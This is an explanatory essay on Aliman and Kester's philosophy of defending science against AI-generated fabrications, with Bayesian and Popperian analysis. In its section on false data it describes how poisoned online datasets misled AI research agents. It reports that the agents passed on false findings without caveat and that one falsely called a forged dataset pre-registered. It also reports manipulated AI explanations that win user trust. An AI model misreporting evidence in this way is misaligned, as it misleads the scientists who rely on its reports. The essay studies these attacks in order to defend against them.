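# Aliman and Kester on defending science against AI-generated fabrications

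## The authors, their papers and the Popperian ideas they start from

In 2021 and 2022 Nadisha-Marie Aliman, a computing researcher at Utrecht University, and Leon Kester, who works on intelligent autonomous systems at the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, asked what scientists could do if someone used language models to attack science. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. By 2021 the best known, OpenAI's GPT-3, could write passages that read like research. Aliman and Kester thought malicious people could already use such systems to fabricate data, papers and peer reviews, and they wanted a defence in place before anyone did so on a large scale.

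Their proposed defence is mostly philosophical and draws on Karl Popper (1902–1994), the philosopher of science who held that nobody can justify a general theory, and that knowledge grows when people guess, criticise their guesses and keep the better ones. The defence depends on the inference that, if Popper was right, science never rested on a body of trustworthy data, so a forger who corrupts the data does less harm than one might fear.

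### The papers

Aliman and Kester first raised the idea in a few sentences of a much broader paper, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), written with Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. The three proposed a standing effort to record AI failures and to imagine how each could have gone worse. Yampolskiy had already made an AI-generated fake academic article for another project. Citing this prototype, they called for studies of "AI-aided deception in science", which they said AI safety and AI governance had so far overlooked. They also wanted a debate about what makes a scientific claim worth accepting, because they expected followers of different philosophies to see the same forgery very differently. The journal *Philosophies* published the final version of the paper on 15 January 2021.

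Seven months later, Aliman and Kester (2021) named the threat and devoted an eight-page paper to it, *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks*. In it they define the threat and sketch a response. They wrote the paper for a safety workshop held online on 19 and 20 August alongside IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, and it appears in the workshop's CEUR proceedings.

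Aliman and Kester published two chapters in *Moral design and technology* (2022), edited by Bart Wernaart. In *Moral programming*, they asked how people could give AI systems a usable model of human morality, and set out much of the theory of knowledge they rely on. In *Immoral programming*, they turned to deliberate misuse. This second chapter is their fullest treatment of AI-generated fabrications in science. It covers three routes of attack (data and experiments, papers, reviews), three defences from the theory of knowledge, and a set of tools under the heading "generic cyborgnetic defence".

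Aliman has since put online a book, *Epistemic Security Augmentation*, which has a chapter of formal defences, and a separate list of informal examples of attacks. In *Flooding the academic zone with shit?*, Acquier and Cossey (2025) introduced a similar term, "academic deepfake", for a pseudo-scientific article that disputed the human origins of climate change and had the language model Grok 3 beta as a co-author.

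### What counts as an attack

Aliman and Kester define a "scientific and empirical adversarial AI attack", or SEA AI attack, as a deliberate malicious act of "specifically crafting AI-generated samples to achieve an epistemic distortion" in science, applied science or engineering. The attacker must intend harm and must use AI-generated material shaped for the purpose, such as a data set, an abstract or a satellite image. "Epistemic distortion" covers any damage to what people believe or how they judge it, for example when they accept a false result, doubt a true one or think a method better tested than it is. The distortion may be the whole aim or a step towards something else, such as a cybercrime or a propaganda campaign. Aliman and Kester call the products of these attacks "deepfake science", a looser term.

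The workshop paper has two use cases. In one, an attacker uses AI-produced data to mislead security engineers. In the other, an attacker uses AI-generated content to manipulate the writing of scientific papers.

In the Observatory paper, Aliman and colleagues sorted AI risks by whether someone caused the danger on purpose or by mistake, and by whether it arose before or after the system went into use. This grid helps to distinguish these attacks from similar problems. Honest errors, such as a chemist misreading an instrument, count as mistakes. So does hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods and invent references in fluent prose. A lobbyist who generates fifty invented references to make a fringe claim look well supported is carrying out a SEA AI attack, whereas a hurried student who pastes an invented reference into a thesis is not, even if the same reference appears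 among the lobbyist's fifty.

A definition based on intent is hard to apply, because an editor can seldom tell why someone fabricated a paper. This makes attacks hard to count, but it matters less for defence, because Aliman and Kester want readers to judge the content, and readers can criticise content just as well if its author was merely careless.

The word "adversarial" can also be confusing. In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on medical AI, person detectors and self-driving vehicles. These attacks target the model, whereas a SEA AI attack usually uses the model as a tool and targets a person's judgement. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) observe in *When AI Persuades* that security research still focuses mostly on attacks on models. They study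 attacks that exploit users' trust through the explanations a model gives them. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since a fake report about a cyber threat could corrupt an automated defence system that learns from such reports and also fool the analyst who reads it.

### Popper on white swans and black ones

Popper's position, critical rationalism, starts from a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Even if every swan anyone has seen was white, it does not follow that all swans are white, since the next one might be black. Hume went further, as the philosopher Danny Frederick explains in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020). It does not even follow that the next swan is *probably* white, because nobody can know whether the swans seen so far are typical of the rest. Replying that nature has been regular up to now only adds another observation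 about the past.

Popper accepted this and argued that science can manage without the missing justification. One black swan contradicts the statement that all swans are white, even though no number of white swans can prove it. Scientists can therefore propose general theories as guesses, work out what each implies about particular events, and check those implications by observation. They reject a theory when it conflicts with an observation they accept, and otherwise keep it for further testing.

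Seeing a black swan doesn't conclusively refute the theory that all swans are white. A general theory yields a prediction only when combined with other statements about the situation, such as that the bird is a swan and that nobody has painted it. If an observation contradicts the prediction, the theory or one of those statements is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Observations also depend on theory. Frederick gives the example of the statement "this is a glass of water", which implies that the liquid will keep behaving as water does, so further tests could overturn it. A falsification is therefore as fallible as anything else. Aliman and Kester accept in *Moral programming* that a theory scientists have rejected may consequently be true after all, if the assumptions behind the observations were wrong.

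Popper answered with a rule for revision. When statements contradict each other, scientists may change whichever one they like, but only if the change solves some further problem besides removing the contradiction. Ideally, it should also yield new predictions that survive testing. The rule forbids changes made only to save a theory. It also lets scientists compare theories without proving any of them, so they can search for better explanations instead of justified ones. On Frederick's account, one unrefuted theory is better than another if it explains more, or explains more simply, and if more of its novel predictions survive testing.

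Popper's method does without justification, which partly reassures anyone worried about forgery, but it still needs observations that people can agree on. A forger cannot prove a false theory, because nobody can prove any theory, but a forger can fake a counterexample, such as a report of a black swan to refute the theory that all swans are white. Critical rationalists can rightly reply that such reports can be tested too, but tests take time, and a language model can fabricate reports faster than anyone can check them.

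Aliman and Kester adopt Frederick's disagreement with Popper about which theory it is rational to act on. Popper said it is the theory that has best stood up to criticism. Frederick thinks this reintroduces induction, since it makes sense only if past survival is a guide to future success. He thinks it is just as rational to act against the best theory as to act on it, and that scientists act against it whenever they try to refute it. For example, Galileo set out to build a telescope although Kepler's optics, the most advanced of the time, ruled one out. Aliman and Kester base what they call adversarial science on this view.

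### The rival view

Many scientists and philosophers instead think about evidence as Bayesians, and on that view fabricated data look much more dangerous. A Bayesian holds beliefs with degrees of confidence and revises them in light of evidence. The new odds on a hypothesis equal the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a report of some effect would appear nine times in ten if the effect is real and one time in ten if it is not. A reader who began at even odds should then be 90% confident after seeing the report. If forgers raise the chance of such a report when the effect is not real to six in ten, the same report supports only 60% confidence. As forgery spreads, even honest reports become weaker evidence. The philosopher Don Fallis made a related argument that deepfake videos are an epistemic threat.

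Aliman and colleagues drew this contrast in a footnote to the Observatory paper. On the Popperian view, and still more on the physicist David Deutsch's extension of it, science mainly aims to find explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that one cannot change their details and still account for the facts. On this view, they write, deception in science is "practically problematic, but without question solvable". "Without question" is surprising, since they hold that anyone can always be wrong. The Bayesian's difficulty also remains, because a Popperian must still decide whether to accept a suspicious report as an observation.

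Some philosophers reject this Popperian starting point. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, John Norton argues that Popper was wrong to reject induction and that evidence bears on theories by degrees, from strong support through weak support to evidence against them. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, he adds that inductive notions are difficult to remove from scientific practice. Frederick's complaint about Popper and practical action is some evidence for this, because it shows that Popper himself failed to avoid them. If Norton is right, data do support theories, and corrupting the data removes some of that support.

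### Dizziness and "post-truth"

Aliman and Kester use the term "epistemic dizziness" for the permanent possibility that one is wrong. *Moral programming* discusses it as a problem for designers, who have to choose a model of right and wrong for an AI system and may later change their minds. Aliman and Kester advise picking a reasonable starting point, without claiming to have proved it, and making it easy to update. The dizziness also has a psychological side, for which they cite research on "affective realism", the way feeling colours perception so that people tend to see what they already believe. These problems are older than deepfakes, and Aliman and Kester conclude that people cannot eliminate doubt but need not magnify it.

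Aliman and Kester reject the word "post-truth" for the same reason. Their 2020 paper on AI combined with virtual reality, *Facing Immersive "Post-Truth" in AIVR?*, already described the era as "supposedly new", and two years later they called the word a misnomer. They argue that the senses never gave anyone direct access to truth, so there was no earlier age of truth. They also argue that people can lose agreement without losing truth, since truth is not the same as consensus.

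This seems correct as a point about truth, but it does not settle how much false material a working scientist now meets or how much effort it takes to check. Both can get worse while the nature of knowledge stays the same. Aliman and Kester do not deny that something has changed. They use "automated disconcertion" for the confusion that the mere existence of convincing fakes creates, and they suspect that propagandists could spread talk of "post-truth" to deepen it.

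### Type I and Type II

Popper's scheme needs someone to come up with explanations, and Aliman and Kester think only humans can do so at present. They call an entity Type II if it can consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge. Type I covers everything they conjecture cannot do this: present AI systems, but also dogs (which they regard as conscious), tools, dreams and language itself. The labels are unrelated to Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2, which are two modes of human thinking. Aliman and Kester hold that a Type II AI must be possible, because no law of nature forbids it.

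In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester use the distinction to argue that people can try to control a Type I system but cannot genuinely share values with it, while a Type II system could share human values but would be no more controllable in the long run than humans are. They rely on the distinction more in *Immoral programming*, where they say that Type I AI cannot mimic explanatory knowledge. If so, a forger's language model might produce text that looks like science, but it could not supply an explanation to a reader who insisted on one.

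By their own philosophy, Aliman and Kester's view of what present AI can know can only be a conjecture, although they sometimes state it as fact. In *AI-Related Misdirection Awareness In AIVR*, they acknowledge that scientists disagree on the question. When they wrote the 2022 chapter, the systems they had tried themselves were GPT-2 and two open-source models, all smaller than GPT-3.

The definition also ties the ability to write good explanations to consciousness, though a system could have the first without the second. A system without consciousness would count as Type I even if it wrote explanations that experts preferred to their own. The defence therefore needs the texts such a system produces to explain nothing, as well as the system itself to lack understanding. People can test the claim about the texts by reading them, without a theory of consciousness, and one good explanation from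 a Type I machine would be a black swan that refutes it.

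## How fabricated data, papers and reviews could mislead science

Aliman and Kester discuss how a forger could interfere with science through the data that researchers analyse, the papers they read and the reviews that help decide which papers are published. Their evidence in 2022 was thin, and much of it came from small experiments with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was already out of date. Researchers have since tested data fabrication on a much larger scale, and AI-written text has become common in papers and reviews.

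### False data

The chapter's main example of false data comes from computer security. Analysts share reports about new attacks, the groups behind them and the software flaws they exploit. Many of these reports come from open sources such as blogs and public databases, and some new defence systems read them automatically. The Conversation's *Study shows AI-generated fake reports fool experts* gives the example of an airline whose analysts act on a false report and look for software bugs that do not exist while a real flaw goes unfixed.

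In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports, then gave it the first sentence of a genuine report and let it write the rest. One of its reports described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, as Russian. When the team fed such reports into a database that security software uses to reason about threats, the database returned wrong answers. They also asked ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, to label 28 real and 28 fake reports each. The professionals labelled 220 of the 280 fakes as true.

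Aliman and Kester cite that result as a sign that fakes can fool experts. But the professionals also labelled 206 of the 280 real reports as true, about the same rate at which they accepted the fakes. They mostly answered "true" and could not tell real reports from fake ones by reading them. The rules also barred them from using search engines, and a working analyst would learn from a quick search that APT41 is not Russian. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many fakes would survive an ordinary check.

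Later work supports the first finding. Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, trained a very small model on an ordinary desktop computer to write false threat reports. Security professionals who tried to tell these from real reports were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. A detection program that the team built reached 98.5% accuracy on test data and 88.5% on unfamiliar data.

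Aliman and Kester also warned that someone could sabotage honest research on a large scale by poisoning the online data it relies on. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested a version of this attack that first targets an AI agent, a program that searches for data, analyses them and writes up the results for a scientist. For each of five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, they took a real dataset and made two falsified versions, one that contradicted what the original supported and one that exaggerated it. They placed one version at a time where the agents' searches would find it, without releasing it to the public. A different member of the team, playing the honest scientist, wrote the research requests without mentioning a dataset.

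The team ran the experiment 450 times with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The agent's report presented the false findings without caveat in 49.56% of the runs, and the agent flagged a problem with the data in only 6%. Even then, it usually blamed a mistake in the method rather than tampering. Google's agent did worst, being fully misled in 62% of its runs, and OpenAI's did best, at 31%. The false data worked about equally well in both directions, so an attacker could apparently choose the conclusion in advance.

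Some agents made the forgery look better than it was. One described a false dataset as pre-registered, meaning its supposed authors had published their plan before collecting the data, although nothing in the files suggested this. Others repeated the forger's criticisms of the genuine dataset. More demanding requests helped. Agents drew false conclusions in 61% of runs when the request was a single neutral sentence and in 27% when it asked for a critical analysis, partly because they downloaded the false data less often. They were not reliably better at recognising it.

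The agents did much better when Gyevnár and colleagues told them to run five checks on each dataset before using it, such as looking for papers that cited it and comparing it with other data on the same subject. No run then ended in a false report without caveats, and the agents flagged the false data in 77% of runs. The most informative checks were the comparison with other data and a search for statistical oddities, while citations and download counts were less informative.

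These results probably do not apply unchanged to all of science. All five topics were social questions on which experts disagree, and a false dataset in physics or medicine might clash with much firmer knowledge. The researchers also told the agents to begin with a search tool the researchers had built. The experiment measured whether the agents were misled, but did not test whether a scientist reading their reports would have noticed. Still, it goes well beyond the evidence of 2021. Unlike Ranade's professionals, the agents could look things up online, yet they passed on the forger's conclusion about half the time.

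### False papers

False papers can deceive scientists, as well as officials, journalists and members of the public who cannot judge the research themselves. Aliman and Kester foresaw that an attacker could make scientists appear to disagree where they largely agree, by generating papers that seem to come from many independent critics. They call this "scientific astroturfing", after the practice of faking grassroots support. An attacker could also create false agreement, with many papers claiming that some security method works. Engineers who believed these papers would be less careful, and the attacker could then exploit the method's weaknesses.

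The first use has a well-known precedent that involved no AI. In 1969 the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". Gyevnár and colleagues describe how companies in several industries later followed a similar plan by paying for research, having professional writers draft the papers, recruiting academics to sign them and hiding their own part in it. Only a rich organisation could afford this. A language model can now draft the papers for almost nothing, though the attacker still needs someone to publish them.

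Fabricated papers can be easy to publish. Aliman and Kester cite a 2014 *Nature* article, republished by Scientific American as *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*, which reports that the computer scientist Cyril Labbé found nonsense papers in more than 30 conference proceedings. The papers came from SCIgen, a program that strings technical words together at random. MIT researchers wrote it in 2005 to prove that some conferences would accept anything. Labbé never found out why people had submitted the papers.

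Aliman and Kester reason that if SCIgen's nonsense papers could get published, fluent text from a language model would get published more easily. That is plausible, but SCIgen papers make no sense to anyone who reads them with care, so the episode mainly shows that some conferences were not reading their submissions. Labbé had earlier used SCIgen to write 102 papers by an invented scientist, Ike Antkare, and put them where Google Scholar would index them. By one common measure of citations, Antkare became the 21st most cited scientist in the world. If people rely on such measures, a forger may not need to persuade any reader.

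Aliman and Kester also had GPT-2 continue a prompt 20 times, using the word "Abstract" and two sentences from their chapter. They did the same with GPT-J, a larger open-source model whose training data included many scientific papers, and picked fragments from both models' output by hand. GPT-2's fragments contained invented references, including an article on "deepfaking theses" in a physics journal, as well as invented research grants and acknowledgements. GPT-J's fragments were more coherent and read like parts of a real abstract.

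This shows that the models could produce such passages, but not how often, because Aliman and Kester did not report how many of the 20 attempts gave anything usable. It is also weak evidence that one model was better than the other. They did not test the fragments on readers. They acknowledged these limits, noting that they had chosen the fragments for illustration and that the output varied widely in quality. The probes matter less now that AI systems can write whole papers.

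The clearest recent case of AI-assisted disagreement is a paper that disputes human-caused climate change and that Acquier and Cossey call an academic deepfake. The journal *Science of Climate Change* published it on 18 March 2025, with Grok 3 beta, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author. The four human co-authors included the astrophysicist Willie Soon, already a well-known climate sceptic. The journal says it exists partly to publish work contradicting mainstream climate science, and it accepted the paper 12 days after submission. Social media posts then presented it as a peer-reviewed refutation.

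Whether this was an attack in Aliman and Kester's sense depends on what the human authors intended. They disclosed both their use of AI and their influence on it. In their statement, they say they pointed out missing papers, including some by Soon and by the journal's editor-in-chief, and that Grok revised its assessment after reviewing them. Acquier and Cossey take this as a sign that the authors steered the model to the answer they wanted. The statement supports that reading, but people who sincerely believed the conclusion might have done the same. The case also differs from the threat Aliman and Kester described, in which a forger passes off machine text as ordinary science, because these authors advertised their use of AI as proof of their objectivity.

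Measurements of AI use in the wider literature are weak evidence about such campaigns. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) collects estimates for papers published in 2024, and those covering all the sciences range from 7% to about 16%. These figures include honest authors who used a model to polish their English. Brewminate's *GPT-Fabricated Papers Are Showing Up on Google Scholar* reprints a study of papers with clear signs of undeclared machine writing, many of them about health, computing or the environment. The researchers worry about the growing possibility that someone could use such papers to manipulate the evidence on politically divisive questions, though the papers alone do not show why anyone wrote them.

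### False reviews

A journal editor usually decides whether to publish a paper after reading reports from a few experts. Someone who faked these reports could block a rival's work or get a bad paper accepted. A dishonest journal could also send authors fake reports to make it look as if experts had examined their papers. Aliman and Kester add that if machines wrote many reviews, those reviews could gradually change which ideas science pursues, even if each one did little harm.

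Aliman and Kester's evidence was a 2020 study by Bartoli and Medvet, *Exploring the Potential of GPT-2 for Generating Fake Reviews of Research Papers*. Bartoli and Medvet trained GPT-2 on real reviews and used it to write six fake ones, two for each of three papers, with a person choosing the best passage each time. They mixed these with three real reviews and asked 16 people, most of them experienced researchers, how useful each one was. For one paper, about 75% of the ratings of the fake reviews were "useful" or better, and respondents found the fakes more useful overall than the real review. For the other two papers, about 30% and 25% of the ratings of the fakes were "useful" or better.

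Aliman and Kester say the study found that such text could "mislead experienced human reviewers", which slightly overstates the result. Bartoli and Medvet did not ask anyone to spot a fake or make a decision based on a review, and half the respondents said they knew little about the papers' subject. An earlier experiment by the same group, using a cruder program, came closer to testing such decisions. Times Higher Education's *Robot-written reviews fool academics* reports that fake reviews mixed in with real ones influenced the outcome in one case in four.

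Machine-written reviews are now common. After researchers complained of strangely long-winded reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, the detection company Pangram scanned all 75,800 of them. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, 21% appeared to be entirely AI-written, and more than half showed some sign of AI use. Detection programs make mistakes, and *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that Pangram's seems to have missed some obviously machine-written reviews. For comparison, an estimate for computer-science conferences in 2023 and 2024 put AI-assisted text at 7% to 15% of reviews, but it used a different method and measured something broader than fully AI-written reviews.

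Reviewers who use chatbots usually seem to do so because they lack time. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that another large AI conference, AAAI, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Unpaid and often junior researchers do most of the reviewing. A tired reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may be breaking the rules but isn't trying to harm science.

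An attacker could still exploit that reviewer. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one serious flaw in each of 200 recently published papers and asked four AI models to review them. The best model caught 60.5% of the flaws and the worst caught 17%. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the unaltered papers, while another did so for all of them.

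King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, nevertheless found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Human reviewers also miss serious errors, so a catch rate of 60% may be no worse than theirs. The danger is greater if many reviewers use the same model, because a forger could then privately test a paper on that model and revise it until the model's reviews listed no problems.

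### Genuine work that looks fake

A forger can do damage even if none of their fakes are accepted, because convincing fakes also make people doubt genuine work. This doubt is called automated disconcertion. In Aliman and Kester's example, a reviewer dismisses a genuine paper by saying that a machine probably wrote it. The reviewer doesn't have to find a flaw in the paper, and the author can hardly prove that a machine didn't write it.

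Ranade and colleagues incidentally measured something close to this. The professionals in their experiment knew that some of the reports were fake, and they rejected 74 of the 280 real ones, about a quarter. At work, each rejection could have meant ignoring a warning about a real attack. The experiment had no comparison group who did not expect fakes, so it cannot show how many of the rejections came from suspicion.

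Detection programs can make the problem worse when fakes are rare. Say one threat report in 20 is fake, and the detector built by Pietrzak and colleagues correctly classifies 88.5% of both genuine and fake reports. Out of 2,000 reports, it would flag about 89 of the 100 fakes and about 219 of the 1,900 genuine ones, so roughly seven in ten flagged reports would be genuine.

### Fraud for gain and sabotage

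In 2021, *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks* described such attacks as "not yet prevalent but technically feasible". Little argument is now needed to show that they are feasible, at least for fabricated data. Whether they have become prevalent depends on what one counts.

Fraud for money or advancement is common and older than language models. Its best-known form is the paper mill, a business that sells ready-made manuscripts to researchers who need publications. AI makes these manuscripts cheaper to write. A customer who wants a line on a CV usually hopes that nobody will look closely at the paper and doesn't much care what it concludes, whereas a saboteur cares about the conclusion and needs people to read the paper or build on it. A rise in machine-written papers is therefore poor evidence of a rise in sabotage.

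Evidence of sabotage is scarce. Ranade and colleagues mention a campaign that Google discovered in January 2021, in which state-backed groups used fake accounts and blog posts to mislead security researchers, but they do not say that the groups used AI. The Grok paper did involve AI, but the intentions behind it are open to dispute. Gyevnár and colleagues call their data-poisoning scenario "so far unobserved".

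A successful attack might well go unnoticed, because the agents in their experiment flagged false data in only 6% of runs. Published papers also seldom reveal a hidden sponsor. The tobacco company's intention is clear from its own internal memo, and investigators may likewise need leaked documents or account records to prove AI-assisted sabotage.

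## The three defences: explanations, content and self-criticism

Aliman and Kester built their three defences on a disagreement with the philosopher Don Fallis about what forgery damages. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis argued that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. His main example, as Harris explains in *Real Fakes* (2022), is the venomous coral snake, whose colouring is very similar to that of some harmless king snakes. A predator can infer a lot from this colouring where only coral snakes live, but less where king snakes live too, because the snake may be harmless. Similarly, a video of a politician's gaffe becomes weaker evidence once people can easily fake such videos.

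Harris extends this to fraudulent science. He argues that people can lose knowledge because fakes probably exist around them, even if they never encounter one. Some will also give up on a question because sorting real studies from fakes would take too long.

Aliman and Kester reply that this threatens only people who want data to justify their beliefs. Scientists who meet deceptive material can instead compare explanations, "without having to consciously update any latent probabilistic credence". Aliman and Kester picture good explanations as stepping stones across a sea of doubt. Someone who gives up one explanation still has the others, whereas someone who relied on accumulated data might have nothing left.

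### Ten papers about a security method

An example, which is not Aliman and Kester's own, helps to test this reply. An engineer is 30% confident that a security method is robust, then finds ten papers that all report it is. Suppose a genuine study would report success with probability 0.8 if the method works and 0.4 if it doesn't. Each favourable paper then doubles the odds. If she treats the papers as independent, she multiplies her starting odds of 3 to 7 by 1,024 (ten doublings) and ends up 99.8% confident. If a forger wrote the papers, the forger has convinced her almost entirely with fabricated evidence.

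Now suppose she allows a 50% chance that one forger wrote all ten, and would have done so whether or not the method works. The probability of seeing ten favourable papers is then:

- if the method works, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.554;
- if it doesn't, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.500.

The papers now multiply her odds by only 1.11, and she ends up about 32% confident. She should also be about 97% sure that the papers are forged, because even if the method works, ten genuine studies would all report success only about 11% of the time. Even if she had started with only a 1% chance of a single forger, she would have ended up about 83% confident instead of 99.8%.

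So a careful Bayesian can also resist a flood of fabricated papers, and Aliman and Kester exaggerate when they suggest that only their own approach prevents a collapse. But if all ten papers were genuine, the engineer's caution means she has learned almost nothing from ten good studies. Fallis described this loss, and a follower of Popper suffers it too, since she also wants to know whether the method has survived ten serious tests.

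Other philosophers doubt that the loss is so serious. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, argues that deepfakes may produce more false positives but the overall threat remains negligible. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, points out that Fallis describes a change of degree, which gives little support to predictions that people will lose touch with a shared reality.

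### Explanation-anchored science

Under the first defence, the engineer asks why the method should work. A good answer would explain how the method stops an attack, and so would imply which attacks it cannot stop. If the ten papers contain only tables of success rates, she has no explanation to accept. Aliman and Kester suggest that scientists could discard experiments designed merely to corroborate a theory, which might rule out all ten papers.

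Aliman and Kester argue that scientists should consider any idea, wherever it comes from, but keep it only if it explains more than its rivals by criteria they have agreed with others. If Type I AI cannot mimic explanatory knowledge, scientists who apply this test will not keep a forger's machine-written text. Aliman and Kester conclude that doing science this way is itself a defence against fabrications.

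The claim about AI was easier to believe in 2022 than it is now. King and Worthington, for instance, rated AI reviews of articles above those of well-paid experts, and a useful review often has to explain why an argument fails. Their ratings don't quite refute Aliman and Kester, because a review may also score well by catching routine mistakes.

A clearer test would be a puzzle whose answer anyone could check. Suppose nobody knew how the designers of an encryption standard had chosen some of its constants, and a model generated the hypothesis that they came from a particular random number generator with a particular starting value.

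If the generator reproduced the constants, the model's answer would be a good explanation by Aliman and Kester's standards. It would explain numbers that had puzzled people, and it would be hard to vary, since a different generator or starting value would normally give different numbers. It would also have been easy to refute, because anyone could run the generator and compare its output with the constants.

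Aliman and Kester could reply that their claim is a conjecture about conscious understanding, and that the model's answer would become an explanation only when people read it. Their chapter allows that a machine's output may "by chance" contain something that people find thought-provoking. But "by chance" poorly describes a successful search for one particular generator. More importantly, the reply would preserve the claim about AI but weaken the defence, because the engineer has only the text to judge.

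If the claim about AI is false, asking for explanations is still worthwhile, but it no longer keeps out all forgeries. It keeps out low-effort ones and makes the forger's job harder, because the forger now needs a mechanism that fits what engineers already know and whose predictions don't fail at once. A capable model may be able to invent one. This should not much surprise Popperians, since people have always produced false theories that explained a great deal, and Popper's remedy was to test them.

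Readers may also mistake a text that sounds explanatory for one that explains. In the study of adversarial explanations by Fan and colleagues (February 2026), the attacker changes only how an AI model presents its explanations, so that people accept wrong answers. The researchers measured how often users went on trusting those answers, and argue that people remain vulnerable to this even if the model itself is robust. They studied persuasive rationales for a model's outputs rather than theories in Popper's sense, so their work doesn't refute the defence. It does suggest that the engineer shouldn't rely on her feeling that a paper makes sense. She needs to work out a claim that would be false if the explanation were wrong, and check it.

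### Trust-disentangled science

The second defence is for scientists to criticise a contribution's content and worry much less about who or what produced it. Aliman and Kester argue that the source of a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. Even liars sometimes say true things by mistake, and a machine's output may be useful. Trying to identify AI-written text also leads to an endless contest between programs that detect it and programs that evade detection.

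Aliman and Kester tried this themselves by giving the title of their chapter to GPT-Neo, a small open-source language model, which returned a sentence about using intrusion detection systems against deepfake science. They used the sentence to introduce their own proposal for a filter before peer review, rather than dismissing it because a machine had written it. They limit this rule to science. Elsewhere, they think, people have good reasons to keep machines out, for example to avoid arguing with automated trolls or falling into a one-sided romance with a chatbot.

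The rule helps against the ten papers in a way that Aliman and Kester don't spell out. An engineer who looks only at content has no reason to count authors. If all ten papers make the same argument, she has only one argument to assess, which removes much of the benefit of writing ten. The rule also protects honest authors whose work a reviewer suspects of being machine-written.

Machine-checked proofs suit this defence best. A mathematician or AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. Readers still have to trust the checking program and check that the formal statement means what they think it means. But they don't need to know who wrote the proof or whether the author is malicious.

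Measurements are much harder to check. Suppose one of the ten papers reports that the researchers attacked a protected system 500 times and broke in three times. The engineer can check the arithmetic and compare the figure with other results, but she cannot tell from the text whether anyone carried out the attacks. Aliman and Kester hope that the content of a message can secure its integrity, "as if connected via an invisible blockchain". That may work for an argument, in which each step has to fit the others, but a competent forger can make up a number that fits the rest of the paper and other published results.

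Unless the engineer repeats the experiment, she has to rely on the people who reported it. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) write that public claims generally depend on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification and tacit trust. They warn that people have incentives to exploit these chains, so relying on sources carries its own risks.

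The Bayesian calculation shows how much the engineer would lose by ignoring sources altogether. She avoided near-certainty because she suspected that one forger wrote all ten papers, which is a judgement about their source. Together, the ten papers raised her confidence by only two percentage points, to 32%. If she then read an eleventh paper reporting success, from a laboratory she knew to be honest and independent, her confidence would rise to about 49%.

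Many proposed remedies for deepfakes therefore try to make sources easier to trust. Provenance records show where a file came from and who has changed it. With attestation, a device or an organisation digitally signs a statement about the file. A laboratory instrument could sign each reading, which would make readings harder to fabricate without access to the instrument. But the security blog post *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* explains that an attestation is a signed assertion and guarantees nothing by itself. Its meaning depends on the system that produced it and on how well that system protects the signing key. A signature might establish that a particular instrument recorded a value, but not that the researcher had put the right sample in it.

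Habgood-Coote thinks people have focused too much on this kind of technology, and that the history of photography suggests a different remedy. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" For decades afterwards, American newspapers altered and staged photographs. This became less acceptable when news photographers developed a professional identity based on recording facts and began to use "faker" as an insult. In Habgood-Coote's view, people can learn from photographs because they rely on a whole social practice, with rules for making and publishing pictures, not just on one photographer or their own eyes.

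Like Aliman and Kester, Habgood-Coote rejects talk of a "post-truth" age and doubts that detection programs are the main answer. But his argument counts against ignoring the source. If the engineer can rely on a measurement because other scientists would punish its author for fabricating it, she needs to know whether the author is a real person who has a career to lose and belongs to a community that punishes fabrication.

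Aliman and Kester's best reply is probably to weaken the rule, saying that a paper's source should never settle whether its claims are true but may help a scientist decide which measurements to repeat first. This would keep their protection against prejudice, and it fits with how *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks* describes the defences, as "complementary". The data-poisoning experiment by Gyevnár and colleagues also somewhat supports putting content first, since comparing a dataset with other data was more informative than looking at its citations.

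### Adversarial science

The third defence is for scientists to attack their own best theories. Aliman and Kester follow Popper in holding that a theory is better the more it forbids. A cautious theory can survive for years because little could contradict it, and people may rely on it even if it is misleading. Scientists who state a theory boldly can find out sooner that it is wrong. They should therefore make strong general claims and try hard to refute them, even when they have no better theory yet.

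The claim that the security method "improves robustness in many settings" is cautious. A bold claim would be that no attacker who changes less than 5% of an input can get past it. The engineer can give the method to a colleague and ask him to break it. If he succeeds within that limit and others can repeat the attack, the bold claim is false, despite the ten favourable papers.

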